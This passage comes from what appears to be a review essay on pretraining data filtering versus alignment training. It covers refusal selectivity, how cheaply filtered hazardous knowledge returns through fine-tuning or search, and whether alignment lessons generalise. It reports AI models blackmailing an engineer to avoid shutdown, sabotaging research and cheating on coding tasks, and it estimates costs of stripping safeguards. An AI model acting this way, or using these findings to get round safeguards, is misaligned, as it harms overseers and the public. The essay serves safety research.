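Steered output was least toxic with about 10% of the text from 4chan. Above that it became more toxic again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. This is probably because more abusive text gives the model a clearer direction to steer along but also strengthens the habit that steering has to overcome. Up to about 10%, adding more of this text helps more than it hurts, and beyond that it hurts more. The 10% figure is rough, since with two ordinary kinds of fine-tuning in place of steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% or 15%, depending on the prompts. Li, Chen and colleagues say developers should find the right proportion for their own models by experiment.

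The benefit also depended on the training method. On the Toxigen prompts, fine-tuning on sample answers reduced toxicity to 39.3 for the clean model and 37.5 for the best of the others, only 1.8 points lower. Training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced it to 38.9 for the clean model and 26.9 for the best of the others.

Most of these tests measure whether a model writes something offensive, not whether it refuses a dangerous request. The team also ran a test closer to refusal, an automated search for prompts that draw out harmful answers. Without steering, the search succeeded about equally often against the clean model (80%) and the one with 10% toxic text (82%). With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the other. The test used 200 prompts, so the gap with steering is 15 prompts and could well be due to chance.

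### Varying what a model knows about a hazard

Producing toxic language doesn't require rare facts, so these results may not carry over to virology. Lee, Han and Yun have evidence on virology from the model they trained to answer hazardous questions after a special token and refuse them without it. This model refused far fewer harmless virology questions than one with plain refusal training, and they wanted to know why.

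Lee, Han and Yun recorded each model's activations just before it answered and looked for the directions along which the questions differed most. The main direction ran from ordinary virology to hazardous biology, but the region that held 90% of the hazardous questions also held 43% of the ordinary ones. Within this overlap, the model with plain refusal training refused both kinds at the same rate. The model trained with the token refused up to 100% of the hazardous questions but no more than about a third of the ordinary ones. They conclude that this model bases its refusals on the answer it would otherwise give, so it can refuse one question and answer another that looks similar.

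If that is right, a model that knows fewer of the answers should refuse less precisely. To test this, the team varied the share of correct hazardous answers in the training examples that used the token, at five levels from 30% to 100%. They left everything else unchanged, including the refusal examples. They trained five models at each level and excluded one whose refusal rates fell outside limits they had set, which left 24.

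Their measure of precision is refusal selectivity:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

The score is 1 if the model refuses only hazardous questions and 0 if it refuses hazardous and other questions equally often. In the earlier test with written answers, the model trained with the token refused 30.1% of virology questions and 87.9% of hazardous ones, for a score of 0.66. Plain refusal training scored 0.49.

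Selectivity tended to rise with the number of hazardous questions a model could still answer when given the token. The Spearman correlation, which compares how the two measures rank the models and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.54. This correlation is moderate and, with 24 models, unlikely to be due to chance.

The correlation between selectivity and accuracy is weaker evidence of cause and effect than it looks. The team set the share of correct answers, but the correlation uses each model's final accuracy, which also varied for other reasons. In a repeat with longer written answers, selectivity across 15 models had a correlation of 0.68 with final accuracy and 0.52 with the assigned share of correct answers. The second figure is the better test of cause, and it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

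There is also some doubt about what the experiment varied. All 24 models started from the same pretrained model, which had already learned a great deal of hazardous biology. Teaching a model wrong answers may also confuse it in ways that simple ignorance would not. The model with plain refusal training started with the same knowledge, yet it refused most of the ordinary virology questions. Knowing the hazard was therefore not enough to make refusals precise; the model also needed training that connected its refusals to what it knew.

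### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

Rathi and Radford expected filtered models to be harder to control, for the reasons Wu gave. To test this, they trained chat versions of their 1.8-billion-parameter models to give one-sentence refusals to common health questions while answering ordinary requests normally. They repeated the training three times for each model and tested each resulting model on new questions of both kinds.

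The model trained with token removal, which had never received the medical words, refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused ordinary requests only slightly more often. This doubling is possible only if the unfiltered model answered at least half of the health questions it was supposed to refuse, so knowing medicine had not made it good at recognising them.

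Document filtering gave a much worse result. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions, so it had mostly learned to refuse regardless of topic. Having to write out the refusal may be part of the problem. When the team trained the models to produce a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one on health questions.

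Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing questions about a subject missing from the training data is easy. Detecting a toxic sentence depends on how its words fit together, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences. But a model trained without medical text only has to detect that a question is unfamiliar. The results for loss masking fit this explanation. That method leaves medical words in the training text, so they are less unfamiliar to the model, which refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model did. Document filtering also leaves stray medical words in the pages it keeps, which may partly explain why it did badly.

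Probes also supported the account. Those fitted to the filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical words almost as well as those fitted to the unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But they had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, because both are unfamiliar to a model trained on neither. A developer who filtered out all of virology could therefore probably teach the model to refuse the whole subject, but not to help with vaccines while refusing questions about making a virus more infectious.

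This limit removes much of the apparent conflict with Lee, Han and Yun. Their harmless questions came from virology and closely resembled the hazardous ones, while Rathi and Radford's came from a general list of instructions with the medical ones removed. The first test required the model to make fine distinctions within a subject, and the second required coarse distinctions between subjects. It is quite possible that knowledge helps with fine distinctions and hinders coarse ones.

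A missed refusal also matters less in a filtered model. An unfiltered model that fails to refuse may give a correct and dangerous answer. One of the filtered models instead told a user that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer, which would not help someone who wants to do harm but could frighten or mislead an ordinary person. Developers of filtered models therefore still have reason to want good refusals.

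### Knowledge, propensity and filtering

O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and propensity is one way to reconcile the two sides. They speculate that exposure to harmful text helps a model control its propensities, while a filter can durably keep out precise knowledge.

This fits much of the evidence. Filtering made toxic language harder to control and did little to protect models against training on harmful requests in general. It worked well against specialist biology and medicine, and it worked better than rewording in the artificial world that Li, Tang and colleagues built, where the hazard was a set of facts about drugs.

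Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report a further result in its favour in *Alignment Pretraining*. They found that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than removing discussion of badly behaved ones. They relate this to Maini's findings on toxic text, but still recommend filters for technical subjects. Kyle O'Brien co-wrote both this paper and the filtering study, so the two are not entirely independent.

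Filtering can change a model's propensities, so the simplest version of the hypothesis, that filtering fails for propensities, is too strong. Longpre's strictest filter halved the amount of toxic text that a model produced, and Li and Chen's unsteered models became more toxic the more 4chan text they were trained on. Problems arise later, when the developer tries to steer or train the model further, or when someone attacks it. Rathi and Radford are more hopeful even here, and expect their results to extend to filtering for vaguer traits and for text that might encourage a model to misbehave, though they have not tested this.

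Lee, Han and Yun's result is harder to explain. They tested the kind of precise knowledge that a filter ought to handle, yet models with more of it refused more selectively. One possible explanation is that refusing is a propensity, even when the question is about facts. A filter could then make a model unable to answer and still leave it bad at deciding which questions to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't have seen this in their results, because their filtered models had no chat training and so had never learned to refuse.

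The hypothesis also doesn't explain why token removal and document filtering led to such different refusals, since both removed medical knowledge. How unfamiliar the subject looked to the model afterwards seems to matter too, and that depends on the filtering method.

Bengio and colleagues make a slightly different distinction, writing that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Medicine is both broad and factual, so it fits both accounts. They differ on narrow knowledge, such as a few steps in the production of one weapon. O'Brien's distinction suggests that a filter should work there, but the contrast between broad and narrow gives less reason for confidence.

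### An experiment to separate the explanations

No experiment described so far varies how much a model learns about a hazard in pretraining and then tests how precisely it refuses. A suitable experiment would train a series of models on the same general text and the same ordinary virology. Each model would also get a different share of the text on hazardous virology, from none to all, much as Li and Chen's team did with 4chan. All would then go through identical refusal training. The researchers would test the models on hazardous questions, ordinary virology and everyday requests, and check any answers to the hazardous questions for usable detail. A second series would replace the hazardous virology with abusive text.

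If a model has to know a hazard to refuse it precisely, selectivity should rise with exposure in both series. If exposure helps only with propensities, and refusing dangerous science isn't one, selectivity should rise only in the series with abusive text. Rathi and Radford's account predicts that the model with no hazardous virology will refuse well if the missing material is unlike its training data, and badly if it resembles the ordinary virology in that data. A third series, without any virology, would show how much of Rathi and Radford's success came from removing a whole subject.

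Pretraining that many models would be expensive, but a smaller test could start with models that already exist. O'Brien and colleagues have published both their filtered and unfiltered models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Another team could give both kinds the same chat and refusal training and compare how many ordinary virology questions they refuse.

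## How easily missing knowledge comes back

A filtered model that is bad at refusing harmful requests can reveal little, but only while it lacks the hazardous knowledge. Someone who has the weights can teach it the missing subject through further training. Someone can also supply the missing documents along with the question, by pasting them into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine.

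*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the work too burdensome. A safeguard should therefore be judged by how much fine-tuning and data it takes to undo it.

### Retraining a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on the kind of specialist biology papers that the filter had kept out. They trained for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than in any of the earlier tests they compared with their own. Safeguards added after pretraining had consistently failed within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. The filtered models held out longer than models that had gone through unlearning by circuit breaking, by a factor of more than ten according to O'Brien's team.

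The difference was even clearer when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models with circuit breaking soon regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This fits the idea that unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in place, where almost any change to the model might uncover it. The filtered models would have to learn the material from the new text, and Wikipedia can't teach a model much specialist virology. A business could therefore remove circuit breaking from an open model by accident when adapting the model to its own documents. Combining the two methods made the models harder to attack through prompts or activations, but added little or nothing to their resistance to retraining.

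It is less clear how far the filtered models had caught up with the unfiltered one when the training stopped. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, where the test ended, which would mean that full recovery takes more training than that. Maiwald and colleagues read the same result as the amount of training it takes to recover the lost performance. A developer deciding whether to release a model would be wise to assume that this much training is enough for full recovery.

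In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing information explains the resistance at all. They base this on short training runs on the same models, in which they could make the gap between the filtered and unfiltered versions shrink or reverse without changing the knowledge either version started with.

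### The price of computation and the price of data

A common rule of thumb puts the computation used in training at six operations for each parameter and each token. For the full test on one of O'Brien's models, this gives:

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

Pretraining the same model took 3.14 × 10²² operations by O'Brien's count, about 2,500 times as many as the attack. It also used about 1,800 times as many tokens.

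Maiwald and colleagues convert this into about ten hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip, which would cost $50 at $5 an hour. They assume that the 17 hours on two chips that O'Brien's team reported covered all four training runs in the test. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost $170, which would still deter almost no one.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could almost certainly run thousands more. But they reply that attackers may be limited by good data rather than computation. An attacker needs a large collection of accurate text on the dangerous subject and enough expertise to recognise that the text is accurate. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. They suggest that collecting good training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and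 that a hazardous collection would be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless one.

The argument is reasonable, but the $200,000 is a poor measure of the difficulty an attacker faces. That sum paid for exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, as well as the documents, which were research papers already published. But the text that would teach the most dangerous steps may be scarce, scattered or secret. O'Brien's team acknowledges that little is understood about how the effort of building such a collection relates to what a model learns from it. The breadth of the subject probably matters too. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering seems to give durable protection when it covers a whole field of science but not when it covers a niche topic, perhaps because a model can relearn a niche topic from a few documents.

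If data is the bottleneck, filtering also creates a security risk. A good filter searches hundreds of millions of documents and sets the dangerous ones aside, so the developer ends up with the collection an attacker lacks. O'Brien's team published its models and filtering code but withheld the discarded documents. A company that filters its data would have to guard or destroy its discarded documents as carefully as it guards its weights.

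### Protein models and the effect of size

For some subjects, the data needed to restore missing knowledge is easy to get. Most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, so Maiwald and colleagues could measure just how much computation was needed. They retrained their filtered protein models on the viral proteins the filter had removed, until each model matched an unfiltered one of the same size.

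Restoring the ability of the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, to predict hidden parts of viral proteins took between 14 and 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at a cost of $47 to $79. The figures are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals. A model with 650 million parameters needed 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and one with 150 million needed less than a tenth of the largest model's minimum. The largest model's ability to predict the effects of mutations took about a third as much computation to restore. Retraining made the 650-million-parameter model slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than its gain on viral ones.

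Some of the lost ability even came back through training on data the filter had allowed. When the team fine-tuned the largest filtered model on experiments with non-viral proteins, the model closed more than half of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations. An unfiltered model with the same extra training also improved and stayed ahead. O'Brien's filtered models gained nothing from training on Wikipedia, probably because Wikipedia is much less similar to specialist virology than one set of protein experiments is to another.

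Recovering the missing knowledge took more resources in larger models, and Maiwald's team thinks this could become a substantial obstacle at much larger sizes. Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to relearn medicine.

Part of the conflict arises because the teams measured retraining as a share of pretraining text, but chose the amount of pretraining text differently. Maiwald's team gave every model the same amount, so a rising share means a rising amount of retraining. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the share can fall even if the amount of retraining stays the same. Glarou and Jaggi also gave larger models more text. Between their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, and their largest, with about a billion,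 the text needed to undo ordinary filtering fell by more than 90% as a share of pretraining text, but only from 0.13 million to 0.10 million tokens. The computation needed still rose about sevenfold, because larger models use more computation per token.

A real difference remains, because Maiwald's larger models needed more text as well as more computation. The team had expected them to need less text, since larger models learn more from each step. They did learn faster, but filtering had left them further behind.

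Even if the cost rises with model size, it may not be much of a barrier. If it grew in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring a protein model a hundred times larger than Maiwald's largest would cost about $8,000.

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with the unlearning method RMU. In their largest models, undoing token removal took about 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU. The RMU model began with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as retraining started.

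That is a much smaller advantage for document filtering than O'Brien's team reported, although O'Brien's filter also removed whole documents. The two studies used different unlearning methods. Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicted medical text, while O'Brien's team measured how well it answered questions.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi tried to make relearning harder with DETER, which combines filtering with active suppression. At regular intervals, they interrupted ordinary training on the filtered text with a step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents the filter had removed. Gradient ascent soon ruins a finished model, but here it did little harm to the model's general abilities. They suggest that the two kinds of training complement each other, with gradient ascent opposing medical predictions while ordinary training keeps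 supporting useful predictions elsewhere.

They then retrained each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. Models with about a billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens after document filtering, 0.15 million after document filtering followed by RMU, and 0.23 million after token filtering. After suppression they needed 2.09 million, more than 20 times as many as after document filtering alone. That ratio was only three in the smallest models and grew at each larger size. O'Brien's attempt to teach models false biology had made them only slightly slower to relearn the real subject.

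Suppression somewhat damaged the models' knowledge of neighbouring science. The suppressed billion-parameter model lost slightly more biology knowledge than the document-filtered one, but less than the token-filtered one. Starting suppression later in pretraining made medicine even harder to relearn, but it also damaged biology knowledge more in the larger models.

Twenty times as much is still a small amount, since the 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. By the six-operations rule, retraining on them takes 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. A chip running at the speed implied by Maiwald's ten-hour estimate would finish in under a minute. Every model Glarou and Jaggi tested reached the unfiltered model's loss within the attack's budget.

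Loss probably makes relearning look easier than it is. No model could learn medicine from 100,000 tokens, roughly one short book, so a filtered model that reaches the target loss after so little text has probably picked up the vocabulary and style of medical papers more than the facts in them. When Glarou and Jaggi continued retraining well past that point, the suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones. But by the end they had lost their advantage over the token-filtered models, so suppression may delay the return of medical knowledge more than it prevents it. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once.

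The choice of measure helps to explain why the studies' budgets are so far apart:

| Safeguard and study | Parameters | Tokens of retraining | Operations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 305 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | Resistance up to this budget on biology questions |
| Filtering, Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion | 1.4–2.4 × 10¹⁹ | Full recovery in predicting viral proteins |
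| Filtering, Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 6 × 10¹⁴ | Full recovery in predicting medical papers |
| Filtering and suppression, Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | Full recovery in predicting medical papers |

O'Brien's attack took about 20,000 times as many operations as undoing the filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model. The difference in model size accounts for a factor of only about seven.

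### Supplying the missing documents

Retraining a model requires access to its weights, or at least to a fine-tuning service, but anyone who can write a prompt can supply a document. To test the effect of supplying one, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a specialist biology paper. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models then answered the questions with and without the abstracts.

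The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when they had the abstracts. Filtering had removed facts about biology, but the models could still understand text about it.

Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how a model processes text, so the model had trouble answering even when the text contained the answer. The same interference would make it a poor assistant for a scientist with a legitimate reason to discuss the paper. Circuit breaking also failed when the researchers first retrained the models on biology and then gave them the abstracts. None of the defences, alone or together, withstood both steps.

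O'Brien's team points out that a person who can find a document with a search engine can also read it unaided, so a model may add little. This argument is persuasive when the person needs one fact from one abstract, but less so when the task involves finding fifty papers, noticing where they disagree and working out what to do next, because most of that work is reading and judging the papers.

OpenAI combined training with search on a much larger scale before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology, and gave it a web browser. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Refusals fell to almost zero with no loss of general ability, and scores rose on many biology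 tests, partly because the model refused less often.

The retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, a closed model, on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average. The retrained model was still far worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The experiment is weak evidence about how easily a model regains missing knowledge, because gpt-oss was missing little to begin with. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. A model that sees half as many examples of a subject can still learn most of it. Wallace and colleagues found this result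 somewhat reassuring, because it may also mean that an attacker would gain little by quickly training gpt-oss on more biology.

### Searching without prior knowledge

O'Brien's test gave the model the right abstract. Outside the test, the model has to work as an agent, deciding what to search for, reading the results and searching again. An ignorant model may be worse at this than an informed one, because it can't search by name for a technique it hasn't learned about.

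Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, compared informed and unlearned agents. They used negative preference optimisation to make a model with 4 billion parameters forget facts about public figures, then tested it with and without tools such as web search. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the reply:

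| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| After unlearning | 44.6 | 68.6 |

Tools reduced the gap between the original and unlearned models from 13.1 points to 6.0. With tools, the unlearned model also did better than the original did from memory. Three other unlearning methods gave similar results, with scores between 61.1 and 67.5 with tools. In a separate test on the contents of books, unlearning lowered the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it to 29.8.

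As a remedy, the team trained the unlearned model on simulated searches and penalised it for looking for or revealing the forgotten facts. This lowered its score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5, but its score on related facts it was supposed to keep also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8. The remedy makes the model less inclined to search but doesn't remove any more of its knowledge. Anyone with the weights could presumably reverse it by further training, as they can with refusals. The team assumed an attacker who controls the prompts and the tools, and did not test one who also retrains the model.

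In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) got a contrary result. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on questions about invented authors. Access to a simulated web search lowered the models' scores both on the authors they were supposed to forget and on those they were supposed to remember. The drop on the authors they were supposed to remember suggests that the models used the search tool badly, regardless of what they knew. The paper's main diagram also indicates that the searchable pages held no record of the forgotten author, in which case searching could not have brought the facts back. The result is therefore weak evidence that unlearning survives access to a real search engine.

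Harder searches depend more on what the model already knows. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines how agents answer BrowseComp, a test whose questions require long web searches. Some agents could answer many of the questions from memory, and the best got 44.5% right without any tools in at least one of four attempts. When agents did search, more than half of their queries started from their own guesses rather than from anything they had found, so they were often using the web to check an answer they already suspected.

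The researchers then removed every document that supported a correct answer from the searchable collection. The average score fell to 6.2%, below the 26.1% that the same models scored with no search tool. Fruitless searching had led the agents away from answers they could give without searching.

To test agents without such a head start, the team wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. From memory, every agent got less than 2% right. With search, they scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on the older test. The new questions don't seem inherently harder, since people searching the web needed about as much effort for both sets.

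These findings are compatible with Chen and Liu's. A question about a public figure usually contains the person's name, so even a model that has forgotten everything about that person can search for it. In a longer search, the model has to guess what the answer might look like before it can find it, and prior knowledge improves the guess. Missing knowledge probably hinders a model little when a user wants one named fact, and much more when the user has a goal but doesn't know which facts would serve it.

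This is still indirect evidence about filtering. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* lacked a few recent facts but knew the fields they came from, and the models in the other two studies had learned the material before unlearning it. A model that had never read any virology would lack the vocabulary as well as the facts, and might search worse than any of these models. But it might catch up as it read, since the documents it found would introduce the terms it needed for its next query.

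### Databases for trusted users

O'Brien and colleagues propose letting a closed model search a database of dual-use literature only for trusted users. Such a database would be easier to manage than knowledge stored in the model's weights, even if that knowledge sits in removable modules. The company running the model could add or withdraw a single paper without training, and record who consulted it. Someone who stole only the weights would not get the literature.

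The search experiments suggest that experts would gain most from a filtered model with access to search. A virologist knows which papers matter and what to ask about them, and so can make up for much of what the model doesn't know, while a novice can't. This favours filtering for a company that worries mainly about helping novices. It also implies that filtering would do less to hinder a malicious expert, who could choose the right papers and paste them in.

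Restricting the database protects only what people can't get elsewhere. Users of a closed model can paste in published papers, although the company can screen what they send. Someone who has downloaded an open model can connect it to any collection. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be necessary to control access to the most dangerous data or to the models. Their protein models give some support to controlling the data, because the models became good at predicting a virus family's proteins only after training on that family, and training on other families helped little. But controls on data would have to apply before the data is published, and most of the sequences that restored the filtered protein models are already in public databases.

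## Do the lessons carry over to situations outside the training data?

A filter removes only the subjects its makers thought to list. If they list dangerous viruses and someone later finds a way to do harm with an ordinary industrial chemical, the filter won't have reduced what the model knows about that chemical. A norm such as "don't help anyone poison people" doesn't depend on a list of substances, and supporters of teaching hope that a model will apply it to hazards nobody foresaw.

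Researchers call it generalisation when training on one set of cases changes what a model does in others. Several studies from 2026 measured this, mostly by looking at misaligned behaviour rather than at responses to requests for help with weapons. Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that goes against what the developers intended, such as deception, blackmail and sabotage.

### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

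Pretraining data includes a great deal of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether a model picks up such behaviour from the text. It compares four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on the same data after a filter removed text about AI, roughly 9% of the total. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus invented documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The documents imitated research papers, news reports, lectures and film plots, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

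The test has 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, the researchers produced about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents. They produced none for the 1,503 questions based on textbook chapters, so the model's answers to those questions show whether the lessons carried over.

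The table gives the share of misaligned answers. For the last column, the models had all gone through the same chat training, which included safety examples, and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The last two rows show extra models that received the bad examples late.

| Pretraining data | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after chat training |
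|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples in the last tenth | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Bad examples in a short final stage | 74% | 68% | 43% |

Good examples helped much more than filtering did, and they helped on the textbook questions too. Filtering also carried over to those questions, probably because it removed a whole subject instead of particular scenarios. The good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by four percentage points, and filtering lowered it by one.

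The lessons only had to carry over to similar questions, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same format and on the same themes. The ordinary base model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two options. The cost of pretraining also limited the team to one run of each model.

The lessons had much less effect when they were less like the test. The team tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories worked far worse than the documents about high-stakes decisions. The researchers suggest that this is because much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or because small models can't generalize from a friendly companion to a decision about deceiving their developers. The models also hardly differed on a questionnaire about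 broad personality traits such as agreeableness.

Timing mattered less than Maini's comparison of a model to an onion suggests. Adding good examples only in a short final stage took about a tenth as many extra tokens as adding them throughout, and both approaches gave the same 9% after chat training.

### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial models. One copy trained on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask the effect of the documents.

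On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps between them. In ordinary conversations, the model with good documents and the one with bad documents scored about the same on most tests, though the first did better in a blackmail scenario and the second did better on a set of difficult moral trade-offs. Both did at least as well as the model with no extra documents. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding problems that they could only "solve" by cheating, all three had about the same average score.

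The documents made little difference in the situations that most resemble real use, which is a serious problem for the more optimistic reading of the first study. OpenAI cautions that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that using a different kind of document or introducing the documents earlier might work better.

### Does learning about bad behaviour encourage it?

Some people prefer to keep a model ignorant of harm because they fear that teaching it about harm will make it more likely to behave badly. *Alignment Pretraining* partly supports that fear. When the bad examples were spread throughout pretraining, misaligned answers rose from 45% to 51% on the article questions but did not change on the textbook questions. After chat training, however, the model trained on those examples gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary model. The researchers think early exposure may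 make bad behaviour easier for later training to target, much as Li, Chen and colleagues found with posts from 4chan.

Models gave far more misaligned answers when the bad examples came in the last stages of pretraining, and chat training did not fully undo this. OpenAI's experiment also added its bad documents late, but they did no lasting damage on the more realistic tests. The two teams used different model sizes, later training and tests, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. A cautious developer would still avoid ending pretraining with a large batch of stories about treacherous AI.

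The good documents also described harm. In many of them, an AI considered deceiving someone or taking power before deciding against it, so the best-behaved models had learned a good deal about deception and taking power. So describing a temptation doesn't seem to instill it in a model, at least when the text also gives a reason to resist. Also removing other discussion of AI lowered the base model's rate of misaligned answers from 9% to 4%, though the difference was only two percentage points after chat training.

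Training a model to misbehave is much riskier than having it learn about misbehaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe earlier findings that models trained to write insecure code can start to deceive users and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* did not prevent it. So a developer has more reason to worry about sample conversations in which an assistant helps a criminal than about an article that explains the crime.

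A story about a scheming AI shows how an AI might act, and a model playing the part of an assistant can copy that behavior. Most technical text on weapons, like a virology paper, contains no AI character to copy. Such text may give a model dangerous knowledge without making the model any more willing to use it. These experiments can't show whether that is true, because none of the added documents taught a hazardous skill.

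### Right actions and the reasons for them

In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude and models from other companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train Claude not to do this. The researchers measured the average rate of misconduct across three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

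The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test. In each, an assistant with a strong goal passed up an unethical way to reach it. This training lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. In the new responses, the assistant still did the right thing but more often explained why. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

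Kutasov and colleagues did not regard this as a full solution, because training on examples so close to the test did not reduce misconduct in a broader automated audit. They warn that such training can make matters worse by hiding the symptom that would have alerted the developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model trained partly on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training.

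The team had more success with conversations in which the user faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant isn't under threat and has no tools to misuse. Three million tokens of this advice lowered the rate of misconduct about as much as 85 million tokens of examples close to the test, and the model trained on it did best overall in the audit.

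The improvement depended on well-reasoned advice, not just on the subject matter. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, leaving mediocre advice on the same dilemmas, misconduct fell only from 22% to 19%.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many described difficult but ordinary conversations, and a narrator explained what the character thought and felt. The benefit persisted after later reinforcement learning. The stories helped, while the rewritten novels in *Alignment Pretraining* had not, perhaps because the stories described in more detail how the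 AI reached its decisions, or because the model was more capable.

The explanations may not be the only cause of these improvements. Responses that discuss values also tend to be more careful in other ways, so the comparison between 15% and 3% doesn't isolate the effect of explaining. The advice conversations also concerned rule-breaking and oversight, as the blackmail scenario does. The model therefore had to apply a familiar principle in an unfamiliar role, which is impressive but easier than recognising a new kind of harm.

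### The same examples with different explanations

Any set of examples fits more than one principle. A child who is told off for hitting a brother could conclude that hitting is wrong, that hitting brothers is wrong, or that getting caught is wrong. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, try to settle such ambiguities before fine-tuning the model on examples. After pretraining, they train it on documents that discuss its "spec", a description of how it should behave and why.

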